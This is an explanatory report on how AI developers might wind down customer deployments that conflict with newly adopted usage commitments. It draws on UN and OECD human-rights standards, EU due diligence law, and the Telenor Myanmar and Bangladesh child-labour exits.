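# How AI Developers Should Wind Down Deployments That Conflict With Newly Adopted Commitments

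## What kinds of conflict arise between a new commitment and an existing deployment?

AI developers publish rules about what people may do with their systems, and tighten them as the systems become more capable and new kinds of misuse come to light. By then, some customers may have built products, staffing plans or public services around a use that a new rule forbids. The developer must decide whether these arrangements may continue, for how long, and who bears the cost of ending them. Much of the useful guidance comes from outside AI, from human-rights standards on how companies should end business relationships and from contract law.

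### Commitments, deployments and wind-downs

A *commitment* is a published rule that a developer sets for itself. One common form is a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and sets conditions on risky ones. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models forbids weapons design, covert influence campaigns and tracking people without their consent, among other things. Other commitments include safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model must have before anyone may use it, and limits on whom the developer will serve, such as a list of supported countries. A usage policy is written as a set of duties for customers, but it is also a public statement of what the developer will not let its models do, so a developer that knowingly keeps serving a customer in breach of the policy breaks its own commitment.

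The kind of commitment determines who is in conflict with it. A usage rule affects only customers who use the model in a prohibited way. Anthropic, for example, stresses that its policy concerns how people use its products and does not exclude any industry as such. A limit on whom the company will serve applies to a customer regardless of how it uses the model. A safety framework can rule out the model itself, which affects everyone who runs it, including those who have done nothing wrong.

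A *deployment* is a model or AI service in use by customers or the public, whether the developer hosts it, a partner runs it or users have downloaded it. The term covers the whole period of use, not only the launch. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that European Union guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, similarly define "use" as use at any moment of a system's life after it reaches the market. A deployment can therefore conflict with a new commitment even if it was approved at launch under older rules.

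A *wind-down* is the planned reduction and ending of a deployment, from the decision to the last follow-up. Switching the system off may take an afternoon. Most of the work comes before and after that, in telling customers, returning their data, helping them replace the service, and checking afterwards that the use has stopped.

### How a model reaches its users

How much of this a developer can actually carry out depends on where the model runs.

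With a consumer app, such as a chatbot on a phone, the developer runs the whole service and deals with each user directly. Business customers more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive answers. In both cases, the developer has options short of cutting off access. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. But an API customer may build the model into a product with thousands of users the developer has never dealt with.

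When a cloud company resells a model, the developer may be unable to see which customers a new commitment affects. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Claude through their Bedrock and Vertex AI platforms, and they host and manage the service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that, subject to one other section of the terms, the technology used gives Anthropic no access to a customer's instance on those platforms, including its inputs and outputs. A developer in that position can still change its terms or withdraw the model from the platform.

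Some governments, banks and hospitals want on-premises installations, in which they run the model in their own data centres, sometimes on a network with no outside connection. The developer can stop sending updates and support, but it generally needs the customer's cooperation to get the model removed.

Developers have the least control over models whose weights can be downloaded. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can take down the download page and write a stricter licence for later versions, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

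### Four situations that look alike

From outside, one developer cutting off a customer looks much like another. The cases differ in what changed beforehand.

In the *core case*, a developer adopts a commitment that conflicts with an existing deployment, even though the customer has kept to its contract. For example, Google ruled out AI for weaponised systems while a September 2017 contract to analyse drone video for the US Defense Department's Project Maven was still running. The customer's complaint of unfairness is strongest in this case because it has done nothing wrong.

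In an *enforcement case*, the rule already existed, but the developer has learned of a breach or become willing to act on one. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith told Microsoft's employees that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, citing standing terms against the mass surveillance of civilians. The customer in such a case cannot say that the rule was unexpected, but the people who rely on the customer's service may be just as exposed as in the core case.

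In a *rejection case*, the customer wants the developer to remove its existing limits, and the developer may lose the customer without having decided to leave. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

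A *commercial case* is one in which a service ends because it is no longer profitable, a newer model replaces it, or a company changes hands. Purely commercial cases are common, since developers routinely retire old models, but the best-known recent case is mixed. OpenAI used a change-of-control clause to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, and said it did so because it doubted that the new owner would keep to OpenAI's terms (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026).

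It can be hard to tell a core case from an enforcement case, because a newly published rule may restate an old one. Anthropic describes its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and in effect from 12 November, as mostly clarification. The section on deceptive campaigns brings together prohibitions that had been spread across several others, so a customer running a network of fake accounts was in breach both before and after the update. But the update also adds controls for models that move physical equipment without human approval. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and a controller that does not depend on the model's output must enforce limits such as speed and force. A warehouse whose robots lacked such a controller could have been in good standing on 11 November and in breach the next day. Because one update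 can create both types of case, a developer has to go through it rule by rule to know which customers are in breach because of a change.

The types matter because a precedent from one does not fully apply to another. Suddenly cutting off a customer that broke its terms is no guide to how to treat one that kept them. Long notice before retiring an outdated model shows that such notice is practicable, but not that it is right when the use is hurting someone in the meantime.

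### Between carrying on and switching off

A developer that finds a conflict has more than two choices.

- *Exempt* the deployment from the new rule, for a time or for good.
- *Let the contract expire*, serving the customer to the end of the term and then declining to renew.
- *Renegotiate*, so that the customer accepts the new rule, or a version of it with extra safeguards. Anthropic leaves itself room for this with certain government customers, whose contracts may tailor the restrictions if the company judges the safeguards adequate.
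- *Restrict some uses* and leave the rest of the service alone.
- *Suspend* the service, with a route back if the customer changes its practice or an inquiry clears it.
- *Terminate* the service.
- *Transfer* the customer to another supplier, or hand it the means to run the system itself. This ends the developer's involvement but possibly not the harmful use.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that Europe's cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

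Developers can combine these options, as Microsoft did in 2022 after revising its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its AI products. According to *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company decided to retire software that claimed to infer emotions, gender, age and other attributes from faces. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, while existing customers had until 30 June 2023, a temporary exemption of just over a year before termination. Microsoft kept the same capabilities for controlled accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. It restricted facial recognition itself. Existing customers had a year to apply for approval of their particular use and would lose access without approval.

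How a model is delivered limits the developer's options. A developer can suspend an API customer within minutes, but it can only request suspension when the model runs on a disconnected government network. While any option short of stopping is in place, the developer is still supplying a use it has publicly judged to be wrong, a drawback that is easy to overlook.

### One rule and three customers

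Suppose a developer commits to barring customers from using its models to infer the emotions of people at work. Similar rules already exist. Anthropic bars emotion recognition "except for medical or safety reasons", and the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, in workplaces and educational institutions, with a similar exception. As reasons for such limits, Microsoft cited the lack of agreement on what an emotion is and the fact that the link between expression and feeling doesn't hold across situations and populations. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, traces the European ban to the imbalance of power between employers and workers, who are poorly placed to object.

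Three existing customers depend on what the rule forbids. We assume they all operate outside the EU, so the developer is legally free to decide what to do.

The first case is a call centre whose software listens to staff on the telephone, scores each of them for warmth and patience, and passes the scores to supervisors, who use them to set bonuses. This clearly breaks the rule. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* lists a very similar case, a call centre that tracks its employees' emotions by webcam or voice, among the practices prohibited under European law. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* puts a call centre that tracks its *customers'* emotions outside the same ban, and the invented rule also allows that use because it protects only workers. The developer could therefore switch off the staff scores and keep the rest. Hungary's data protection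 authority required a similar change in a 2022 case, when, as Future of Privacy Forum recounts, it made Budapest Bank stop analysing emotions in its voice analysis. The remaining problem is timing, because the employer wants months to rebuild its bonus scheme, and during those months its staff would keep working under scores that the developer no longer believes in.

The hospital is a harder case because it is not clear that it breaks the rule. Before night shifts, it screens clinicians' faces and voices for exhaustion and sends the worst affected home. The AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and systems that detect tired pilots or drivers fall outside the ban. But the European guidelines say that the medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout, so a tool that reports both "exhausted" and "distressed" is partly outside the ban and partly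 within it. The Future of Privacy Forum concedes that the distinction is thin, since observers can mistake facial signs of fatigue and pain for emotion. The developer has to work out the purpose of its own rule before it can say whether the hospital must stop. It also has to consider patients, who are not party to the contract and could be harmed if an exhausted surgeon goes unnoticed in the week after the tool is switched off.

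The reseller builds the model into office software and sells it to firms whose names the developer never sees, so the developer hardly knows how the model is being used. Some of these firms may score their staff as the call centre does. Others may only transcribe meetings, with a mood indicator that nobody looks at. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a transcription tool that can also infer emotions as an example of a system whose status under the European ban is unclear. One of the firms could be another hospital. The developer cannot write to these users, count them or check on them. Terminating the reseller's contract would cut off all of them, including those who have never broken the rule. The developer could instead tell the reseller to pass the rule on, but it would then be relying on the reseller to police a use that the reseller earns money from.

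Sending all three customers the same 90-day notice would work badly in each case. The call centre's staff would be scored for another three months, the hospital might not have a tested replacement by the deadline, and the reseller's end users might not hear about the notice until the service stopped working.

Each customer can still ask for an exception or more time, and there are four main arguments about how the developer should respond. The argument for *grandfathering*, or exempting existing arrangements from a new rule, is that customers who signed in good faith should keep what they bargained for. The argument from *notice* is that the developer owes customers enough warning to find a replacement, but not an exemption. The argument from harm to *dependants* is that the developer should not stop the service until everyone who would be hurt by its loss, including people outside the contract,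 has some other protection. The argument from *leverage* is that a supplier who stays can press the customer to change its harmful conduct, while one who leaves may make room for a less careful rival.

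## What do human-rights standards ask of a company that ends a business relationship?

The arguments from leverage and from harm to dependants come largely from the field of business and human rights, where clothing brands, oil companies and lenders have long had to decide whether to leave partners that abuse people. The field's central text is the UN Guiding Principles, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They do not legally bind companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, also publishes voluntary Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which it keeps in line with the UN text.

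Both standards concern harm to people, which breaking a company rule does not always cause. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), a guide to the principles, explains that an adverse human rights impact occurs when an action removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. A customer can break a developer's new commitment without having such an impact, for example by using a model in a country that the developer has just removed from its list of supported countries. In that case, the standards give the developer no reason to end the relationship, but they still apply to any harm that ending it would cause.

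### Three degrees of involvement

Guiding Principle 13 distinguishes harm that a company causes or contributes to through its own activities from harm by a business partner that is linked to the company's operations, products or services. The company's duties depend on which of the two applies. Guiding Principle 19 and its official commentary, available in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 19*, set out most of these duties, and a later principle adds the duty to repair damage.

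- A company that *causes* harm should stop it and repair the damage.
- A company that *contributes* to harm should stop its own contribution, help to repair the damage, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains.
- A company that is only *directly linked* to harm should use its leverage to get the partner to stop, and should consider leaving if it has too little leverage and cannot get more. It has no duty to repair the damage itself, though it may choose to help.

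The idea that a company should leave only as a last resort applies mainly to the third case. *Responsible Disengagement*, the Ethical Trading Initiative's guidance for companies leaving suppliers, includes "engagement over exit" among ten principles for any company thinking of leaving. That is sensible advice for a company that is only linked to a harm, but a company that contributes to one has to stop contributing, whether or not it has leverage or has tried persuasion first. A developer that treated exit as a last resort in every conflict would be giving itself permission to keep contributing to harm.

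Stopping a contribution doesn't always mean ending the relationship, however, since restricting the harmful use may be enough.

### Which degree applies to each customer

Contributing to a harm is hard to distinguish from being linked to it when the product is a general-purpose model. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) counts help as a contribution only if it is substantial, and gives two examples similar to the call centre that scores its staff's emotions. In both, a company sells a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and chat tools, and flags fatigue, aggression and negative remarks about the employer. One customer uses it in a warehouse to identify and dismiss people it believes are organising a union. The OECD judges that the vendor contributed to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to hurt people, the design lacked safeguards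 and the customer had a bad record. The other customer, an academic institution, gets the system for a study of productivity but also monitors its own staff without their informed consent. The OECD judges that the vendor did not contribute to this harm because the stated use was harmless and nothing marked the customer as high-risk.

By that reasoning, a developer that sells the call centre a ready-made tool that scores employees' emotions contributes to any harm the scores cause. If the developer sells only a general model, and the call centre's own programmers tell it to score warmth and patience, the developer probably starts out as directly linked to the harm.

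A new commitment can raise a developer's degree of involvement in harm from an old deployment, and with it the duty to stop. The OECD describes a company that buys labelled medical images from a firm whose workers suffer mental harm from the labelling. The buyer is only linked to that harm at first, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may become a contributor. The same should hold for a developer that keeps selling to a call centre that scores its workers' emotions. Once it has published a rule against this practice and knows that the call centre does it, the developer can no longer say that it did not foresee the problem.

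The standards already expect companies to look for harms connected with their products, so a developer that published fewer rules in order to stay ignorant of those harms would be failing at that earlier step.

The developer's involvement in harm at the hospital may depend on how it leaves. Screening clinicians' faces and voices intrudes on their privacy, and a readout of "distressed" could damage a career. If the hospital configured the tool itself, the developer is at most linked to that harm, but the developer would be the one deciding to switch the tool off. The Ethical Trading Initiative holds companies responsible for repairing harm that they cause or contribute to by disengaging, so if switching off the tool led to a patient's injury, the developer could be much more closely connected to that injury than to the intrusion on clinicians.

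The reseller's customers also count as business relationships of the developer, even if it has never heard of them, because the United Nations includes indirect relationships beyond the first tier. The developer is directly linked to any firm that uses the reseller's software to score its staff, but is not involved in harm where a firm only uses it to transcribe meetings. The OECD suggests that companies write conduct requirements into their contracts with sales partners, train those partners, and give them a way to report risks. A developer that received such reports and ignored them would move closer to contributing to the harm.

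### When the harm is only linked

For a linked harm, Principle 19 and its commentary amount to a series of questions.

1. *Can the company change the partner's behaviour?* This is what *leverage* means: the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company that has leverage should use it.
2. *If not, can it gain that ability?* The commentary suggests offering training or other incentives, or working with others. The Ethical Trading Initiative has a decision tree for this. The company considers its own efforts, then help from another body such as a government or an investor, then joint action with its peers, and checks each time whether the added influence would be enough.
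3. *What harm would leaving do?* A company that still lacks leverage should consider ending the relationship, taking into account credible assessments of what that would do to people's rights.
4. *Is the relationship "crucial"?* It may be if it provides something essential to the company's business that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere.
5. *How severe is the abuse?* Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how far anyone can restore them to their earlier position. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before deciding whether to leave.

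A company that stays in the relationship should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of staying.

AI developers often have more leverage than this procedure allows for. The OECD points out that a vendor can restrict the customer support, updates or servers that an AI system needs, even after the sale. A developer that hosts the call centre's model can agree to continue service only if the scoring stops. It has much less leverage over the reseller's customers.

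The weakness of these steps is that none has a deadline, so a company can go on exercising leverage for years without result. It is expected to move faster only when the harm is more severe, and the company itself usually judges severity. The commentary recommends independent expert advice, more strongly as cases become more complex, but lets the company choose its experts.

### Staying, suspending and leaving

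Under the OECD's 2023 revision of its Guidelines, as quoted in OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 25*, a company may continue the relationship while it works to reduce the harm, suspend it during that work, or disengage as a last resort. It can disengage if attempts at mitigation have failed, if it judges mitigation not feasible, or because the harm is severe. The OECD often prefers that a company continue the relationship when it can show improvement or a realistic prospect of it.

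If an abuse is severe enough, a company may end the relationship without first spending months on persuasion, even though leaving is described as a last resort.

A company that leaves should consult the people concerned in good time and, where possible, take reasonable steps to limit the harm of its departure. *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts*, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in August 2023, warns companies under public pressure that leaving may improve their reputation without improving anything for local people. Critics had already made this complaint about the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor's exit from Myanmar.

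The Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, turns these duties into four stages.

*Early preparation* begins before anyone wants to leave. The company writes an exit policy, decides who will be in charge, finds out how much its partners depend on it, and adds terms on responsible exit to its contracts. The guidance reproduces a model clause that requires the party ending the contract to consider the harm from ending it, work with the other party to reduce that harm, and give reasonable notice.

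At the *decision-making* stage, the company assesses the risks of leaving and its own leverage. A small buyer leaving a factory with many clients may only need to talk to the supplier and its own staff. A withdrawal that could disrupt a whole region calls for a thorough study with workers and others. According to the guidance, managers and commercial teams often bring in human-rights staff only after making the decision, when the damage may already be done.

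During *execution*, the buyer follows a written plan with a phased timetable. The timetable's length depends partly on how much of the supplier's capacity the buyer was using. Trade unions have reported that suppliers delay telling workers that a buyer is leaving because they fear the workers will leave too, so the guidance advises buyers to ask for written confirmation that the workers know. An AI developer could likewise ask its reseller to confirm in writing that end users know about the wind-down.

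*Post-disengagement action* means keeping complaint channels open, checking whether the protective measures worked, and repairing harm. This typically lasts about six months.

The guidance draws on earlier publications and on interviews with companies and experts. It is good evidence of what practitioners consider workable, but it does not measure whether companies that follow the four stages do less harm than others.

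### The OECD's guidance for AI

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* covers companies that supply inputs to AI, develop it or use it. Its passage on activities that are hard to stop comes closest to the core case. When a company is causing or contributing to harm through such an activity, and operational, contractual or legal obstacles prevent it from stopping quickly, the OECD advises it to draw up a roadmap for doing so. These obstacles can include long-term contracts, the provision of government services and reliance on a business relationship. The OECD also says companies may benefit from explaining publicly why the matter is complicated and what they are doing to stop over time.

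For a developer with two years left on a contract, a roadmap with dates and shrinking permissions would be a wind-down. Without them, the roadmap could become an indefinite exemption, since this advice sets no maximum length. Where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD says that a company should cease deployment responsibly until it can manage the risks. The guidance also lists retirement from production as part of responsible deployment, so a developer should plan for a system's retirement while it is still in service.

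The OECD says that relationships between AI companies change constantly and that understanding the full implications of ending them will take more research and consultation. It adds that ending a relationship may sometimes be impossible, because AI is becoming a basic part of doing business and only a handful of companies make general-purpose models or advanced chips. A company that cannot end a relationship should report the situation internally, keep monitoring its partner and revisit the decision when circumstances change. It may also want to explain publicly why it is staying and how it is using its leverage.

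These reasons mostly concern a customer that cannot do without its supplier. The developer of a general-purpose model is the supplier. A lack of alternatives does not stop it from leaving, but makes its departure more harmful to those who depend on it and gives it more leverage while it stays.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, said the OECD guidance fell short of its expectations. It values the step-by-step method and the emphasis on consulting the people affected, but objects that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do. It also faults the OECD for not identifying governments as users of AI, and as possible misusers under repressive regimes. This omission matters for wind-downs because the OECD treats the provision of government services as a reason why stopping may take time. That is reasonable for a benefits office, but much less so for a security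 agency that uses a model to track dissidents.

### What European law now requires

The EU has turned some of these expectations into law, though the law will have little effect on AI developers. *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, obliges very large companies to look for and address harm to human rights and the environment. The law firm Clifford Chance explains in *Omnibus I* (2026) that the original directive required companies to terminate a relationship as a last resort if they had no reasonable expectation of ending the harm. A package of amendments called the Omnibus removed that duty in February 2026. A before-and-after table in ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* shows that only responsible suspension remains. Companies may still terminate where their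 contracts allow it.

The European Union's final text is *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). When other measures have failed, a company must not start or extend business with the partner connected to the harm until the harm has been dealt with. It must also suspend the activities concerned if the law governing the relationship entitles it to, and adopt a stronger action plan if it can reasonably expect the plan to work. As long as that expectation remains reasonable, the company does not face penalties merely for continuing to deal with the partner.

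Before suspending, the company must compare the harm it is trying to end with the harm suspension would cause. It need not suspend if it can reasonably expect the effects of suspension to be "manifestly more severe" than the existing harm, but it must be ready to justify that decision to the regulator. If the two harms look about equal, it must suspend. This rule is firmer than the Guiding Principles, under which companies should weigh the harm of leaving, with no indication of how heavily. A company that suspends must give reasonable notice, take steps against the effects of the suspension and keep the decision under review.

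The directive is now weaker than the OECD Guidelines on consultation. The Omnibus removed the duty to consult affected people about a decision to suspend or terminate a business relationship, but kept it for identifying harms, drawing up action plans and designing remedies. Under this law, the hospital's patients and clinicians would have no right to be consulted on whether the service stops.

The directive will apply to few companies. It covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU. Member states must write it into national law by 26 July 2028 and apply it from 26 July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

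Even for a developer of that size, the rules on suspension probably do not cover its customers. The directive applies to the company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". Downstream, that chain includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. The call centre and the hospital do none of these things. The reseller may count as a distributor, but it is unclear whether access to a hosted model is a "product" in this sense, and the firms that buy from the reseller would still fall outside the chain. Campaigners had asked for broader coverage, arguing in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC call for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* that technology companies need to examine what happens after the sale, partly to build the evidence for ending abusive relationships.

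### A supplier leaving a buyer

Most of the detailed advice is written for buyers leaving suppliers, but an AI developer ending a deployment is the supplier. The directive's preamble illustrates suspension with a company that depends on a supplier whose business is linked to child labour. The Ethical Trading Initiative defines disengagement as cutting orders or ending supply relationships.

The basic duties still apply when the company ending the relationship is the seller rather than the buyer. The United Nations counts those who receive a company's products or services as part of that company's value chain, and the OECD's AI guidance deals directly with vendors and their customers. The idea of a crucial relationship is harder to apply. The commentary on Principle 19 gives the example of a relationship that provides an essential product or service with no reasonable alternative source. Revenue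 from a developer's biggest customer does not fit that description well, so the developer cannot easily use it to justify staying. But the customer may well depend on the developer for such a product or service, and the developer should include that dependence when it assesses the harm of leaving.

A developer that withdraws a hosted model stops the customer's harmful use of it, and the harm resumes only if the customer finds a substitute. A clothing brand that drops an abusive factory has less effect, because the factory can go on mistreating the same workers while it sews for other brands. The case for treating exit as a last resort is therefore weaker for a developer with no close rivals than for a brand that is one of twenty buyers, but it is stronger if a less careful competitor can replace the developer within a week.

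Buyers and AI developers differ most in whom a gradual exit helps. A brand that reduces its orders over a year keeps paying for work in the meantime, which usually helps the people it is trying to protect, whereas a developer that phases out a model gradually keeps supplying the means of harm. The extra months protect people who rely on the service, such as the hospital's patients, but prolong the harm to people the customer uses it on, such as the call centre's staff. A developer therefore has to distinguish these two groups before adopting the buyers' timetables.

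## What harm have companies caused by leaving badly?

When the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor left Myanmar in March 2022, its departure endangered largely the same people who relied on its service. Its 18 million customers needed the network to reach hospitals, banks and one another. Telenor also held records of whom they had called and where they had been, at a time when a new military government was hunting its opponents. The company kept the network running by selling it, but the sale also gave the buyers those records.

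This is the closest well-documented precedent for a technology company's exit. It most resembles a rejection case, except that the demand to drop limits came from a government that could imprison the company's employees. Much of the public record comes from the *Final Statement* (2025) of Norway's National Contact Point (NCP), which hears complaints under the OECD Guidelines but cannot order compensation.

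### How Telenor left Myanmar

Telenor began operating in Myanmar in 2014, during a period of partial democracy. Its customer records included names, addresses, ID numbers, locations and call logs, according to SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that monitors companies, later brought the complaint to the NCP. The authorities also required equipment that could intercept calls and messages in real time. Telenor bought, installed and tested it but refused to switch it on because of the danger to users and the European sanctions that Norway adopted in 2018.

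The army seized power on 1 February 2021 and pressed Telenor to activate the equipment. Telenor resisted, though it later said it would probably have given in if the army had threatened its employees. But after the coup it complied with every request for historical data (records of past calls and locations). It received 153 such requests in 2021, each of which could cover several people.

Telenor considered returning its licence to the government, switching off the network at once, or selling the business. It chose to sell, and on 8 July 2021 announced a $105 million deal with M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. Later that month SOMO complained on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar, which stayed anonymous for safety. They feared that the sale would make user data accessible to the junta. Telenor replied that the sale would preserve service for millions of people and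 keep a fourth operator independent of the regime.

By November, the second of those reasons no longer held. The junta would approve the sale only if a local company took the majority stake, and that company turned out to be Shwe Byain Phyu Group, which had close ties to the military. Telenor ran an integrity check on the group but never spoke to its representatives.

In December the complainants asked whether they could trust Telenor not to transfer user data while their case was open. The parties left the question to mediators, but Telenor put off mediation until its exit was complete, citing the safety of its staff. The sale closed on 25 March 2022, and mediation began in June. By then the new owners had the data and the interception equipment.

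Telenor says it could not have deleted the data before leaving. Its data centre was in an area under martial law. Deleting the records would have taken long enough for the army to notice, and employees caught doing it there might have been executed without trial.

### What the contact point found

The Norwegian NCP concludes in paragraph 70 that Telenor had no exit strategy before the coup and had not allowed for full military rule. In January 2021 a consultancy had warned Telenor that the authorities' demands had become more severe over the past year. Telenor had also made activating interception a "red line", so the NCP notes in paragraph 124 that a forced exit was not unrealistic. In paragraph 147 it lists measures that might have helped if Telenor had started them earlier, such as storing less data, teaching customers about the risks, preparing evacuations, and joining other companies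 to build leverage over the military.

The human-rights impact assessment that Telenor gave the NCP covered immediate abandonment and insolvency, neither of which happened (paragraph 87). According to the findings on due diligence, Telenor should have started a thorough new assessment when a military-linked company became the likely majority owner (paragraphs 97 and 119). It should also have required the buyer, M1, by contract to adopt specific human-rights policies, but it settled for an ambition that M1 expressed orally (paragraphs 80 and 141).

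After the coup, Telenor's rule was that employee safety always came first. In its most disputed finding (paragraph 115), the NCP agrees that protecting employees is a core responsibility, but considers it improbable that the danger to them always outweighed every possible measure to protect customers. It says Telenor should have compared the risks case by case.

Telenor reported at least 125 calls and meetings about human rights in Myanmar during 2021. But the NCP received no specific information that the company had consulted people who could be harmed (paragraph 122), and it found that nobody had asked the complainants about options for a responsible exit (paragraph 148). Confidentiality can restrict such conversations during sale negotiations, but this sale had been public since July.

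The complainants had also accused Telenor of disclosing too little. Telenor had stopped publishing the authorities' orders two weeks after the coup because it feared reprisals against staff, and the NCP accepts in paragraph 117 that full openness may be impossible in a conflict. But in paragraph 121 it criticizes Telenor for never teaching customers, before or after the coup, how to protect themselves against misuse of the authorities' data requests. Telenor's internal review recommended writing risk assessments as separate documents, because the company had mixed them with other sensitive material, which made them hard to share.

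The NCP says that giving user data to a junta that uses it to watch political opponents may count as contributing to harm (paragraph 133). It does not decide exactly how involved Telenor was, but expects the company to help repair the damage in proportion to its contribution. It recommends that Telenor support a fund to help people in Myanmar whose digital records put them at risk (paragraph 150). The two sides agreed in 2022 to explore such a fund, but later disagreed about its purpose and design. The complainants proposed that Telenor pay $180 million, or $10 per former customer, which is more than the price of the whole business. Telenor thought the fund should only raise awareness of digital risks.

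The evidence behind these findings is incomplete. Telenor withheld its assessments of the sale, saying that they could endanger people in Myanmar, and the NCP would not accept documents that it could not show the complainants. The NCP therefore cannot rule out that Telenor did more than it could prove. The finding on planning is better supported, because Telenor acknowledged in its own review that it had given little attention to exit options before the crisis.

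### Telenor's reply and the cases in court

Telenor (2025) responded the day the findings came out. It said it was forced to leave, and that an employer cannot give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk. It accused the NCP of overlooking critical facts by leaving out confidential information. It agreed that companies should plan their exit before entering unstable markets, but noted that international standards did not formally include this until 2022 or 2023.

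The point about dates is fair, and the NCP left open whether the Guidelines strictly required an exit strategy at the time. The safety argument is a strong defence of refusing to delete data under martial law, but it does much less to explain why Telenor asked so little of a Lebanese buyer in the contract, or why it did not store less data in the years before the coup.

The legal cases mostly concern what Telenor did before it finished leaving. On 8 April 2026 the Justice and Accountability Initiative, a Swedish non-profit, filed a class action in Norway over data that Telenor's subsidiary gave the junta between the coup and the sale. Hallam (2026), in *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data*, reports that the suit seeks €9,000 for each affected customer. The suit links the disclosures to the execution of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a hip-hop singer and former lawmaker, and to the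 jailing of an activist, Aung Thu. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA*, an account from the claimants' side, puts the total at 1,253 or more telephone numbers and alleges that the parent company recommended compliance in some cases. Telenor says that it had no real options and that the junta alone is responsible for how it treats its citizens.

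No court has yet ruled on whether Telenor is liable. According to SOMO's timeline, the district court allowed the class action to proceed on 17 September 2026, and Telenor appealed in October. The NCP did not examine individual cases, but it thought it probable that Telenor's data could have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the authorities identify people.

Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters on 15 September. They are investigating whether the company aided crimes against humanity through the data disclosures, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). In a separate part of the inquiry, which concerns the sale itself, police suspect that Telenor transferred sanctioned surveillance equipment to the buyers without the foreign ministry's permission. In October a customer complained to the EFTA Surveillance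 Authority, which monitors Norway's compliance with European market rules, that Norway had failed to protect his data when Telenor sold the business, according to Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026).

Telenor completed the sale almost fourteen months after the coup. Its customers kept their telephone service during that time, but the slow exit was also dangerous for them because the junta continued to get their data.

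### The children who lost their jobs in Bangladesh

In an older case from the clothing industry, children lost their livelihood before anyone had arranged a replacement. In 1992 the US senator Tom Harkin introduced the Child Labor Deterrence Act, a bill to ban US imports of goods made by children. It never became law, but factories in Bangladesh, which sold most of its garment exports to the United States, dismissed child workers to protect their orders. This is close to a core case, since the factories applied a new rule to existing jobs and the children had done nothing wrong.

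Alam interviewed some of these children for *Thank You Mr. Harkin, Sir!* He reports that UNICEF and the International Labour Organization (ILO) made follow-up visits and found dismissed children crushing stone and hustling on the streets, work that was more hazardous and exploitative than their factory jobs. Mother Jones (1999) reports that UNICEF researchers also found some in prostitution. Many girls stayed at home to do housework, and some married to ease their families' money problems.

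The usual figure for the dismissals is 50,000. Alam traces it to an October 1994 press release from the garment employers, who opposed the bill and so had a reason to choose a high number. A UNICEF worker confirmed to him that the jobs "went overnight", which supports the speed of the dismissals but not the total. Neither he nor Mother Jones reports what share of the children went into each kind of work. The visits show that some children ended up worse off, but not that most did.

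In July 1995 the employers' association, UNICEF and the ILO agreed instead that factories would hire no more children under 14, and that those already employed would move to special schools and receive a monthly stipend in place of their wages. In the first survey that year, inspectors visited about 2,100 factories and found child labour in roughly 42.5%, according to New Tactics, which collects human-rights methods. By 2000 the proportion had fallen to 4.5%. The 1995 survey also suggests that many children had remained in the factories after the earlier dismissals.

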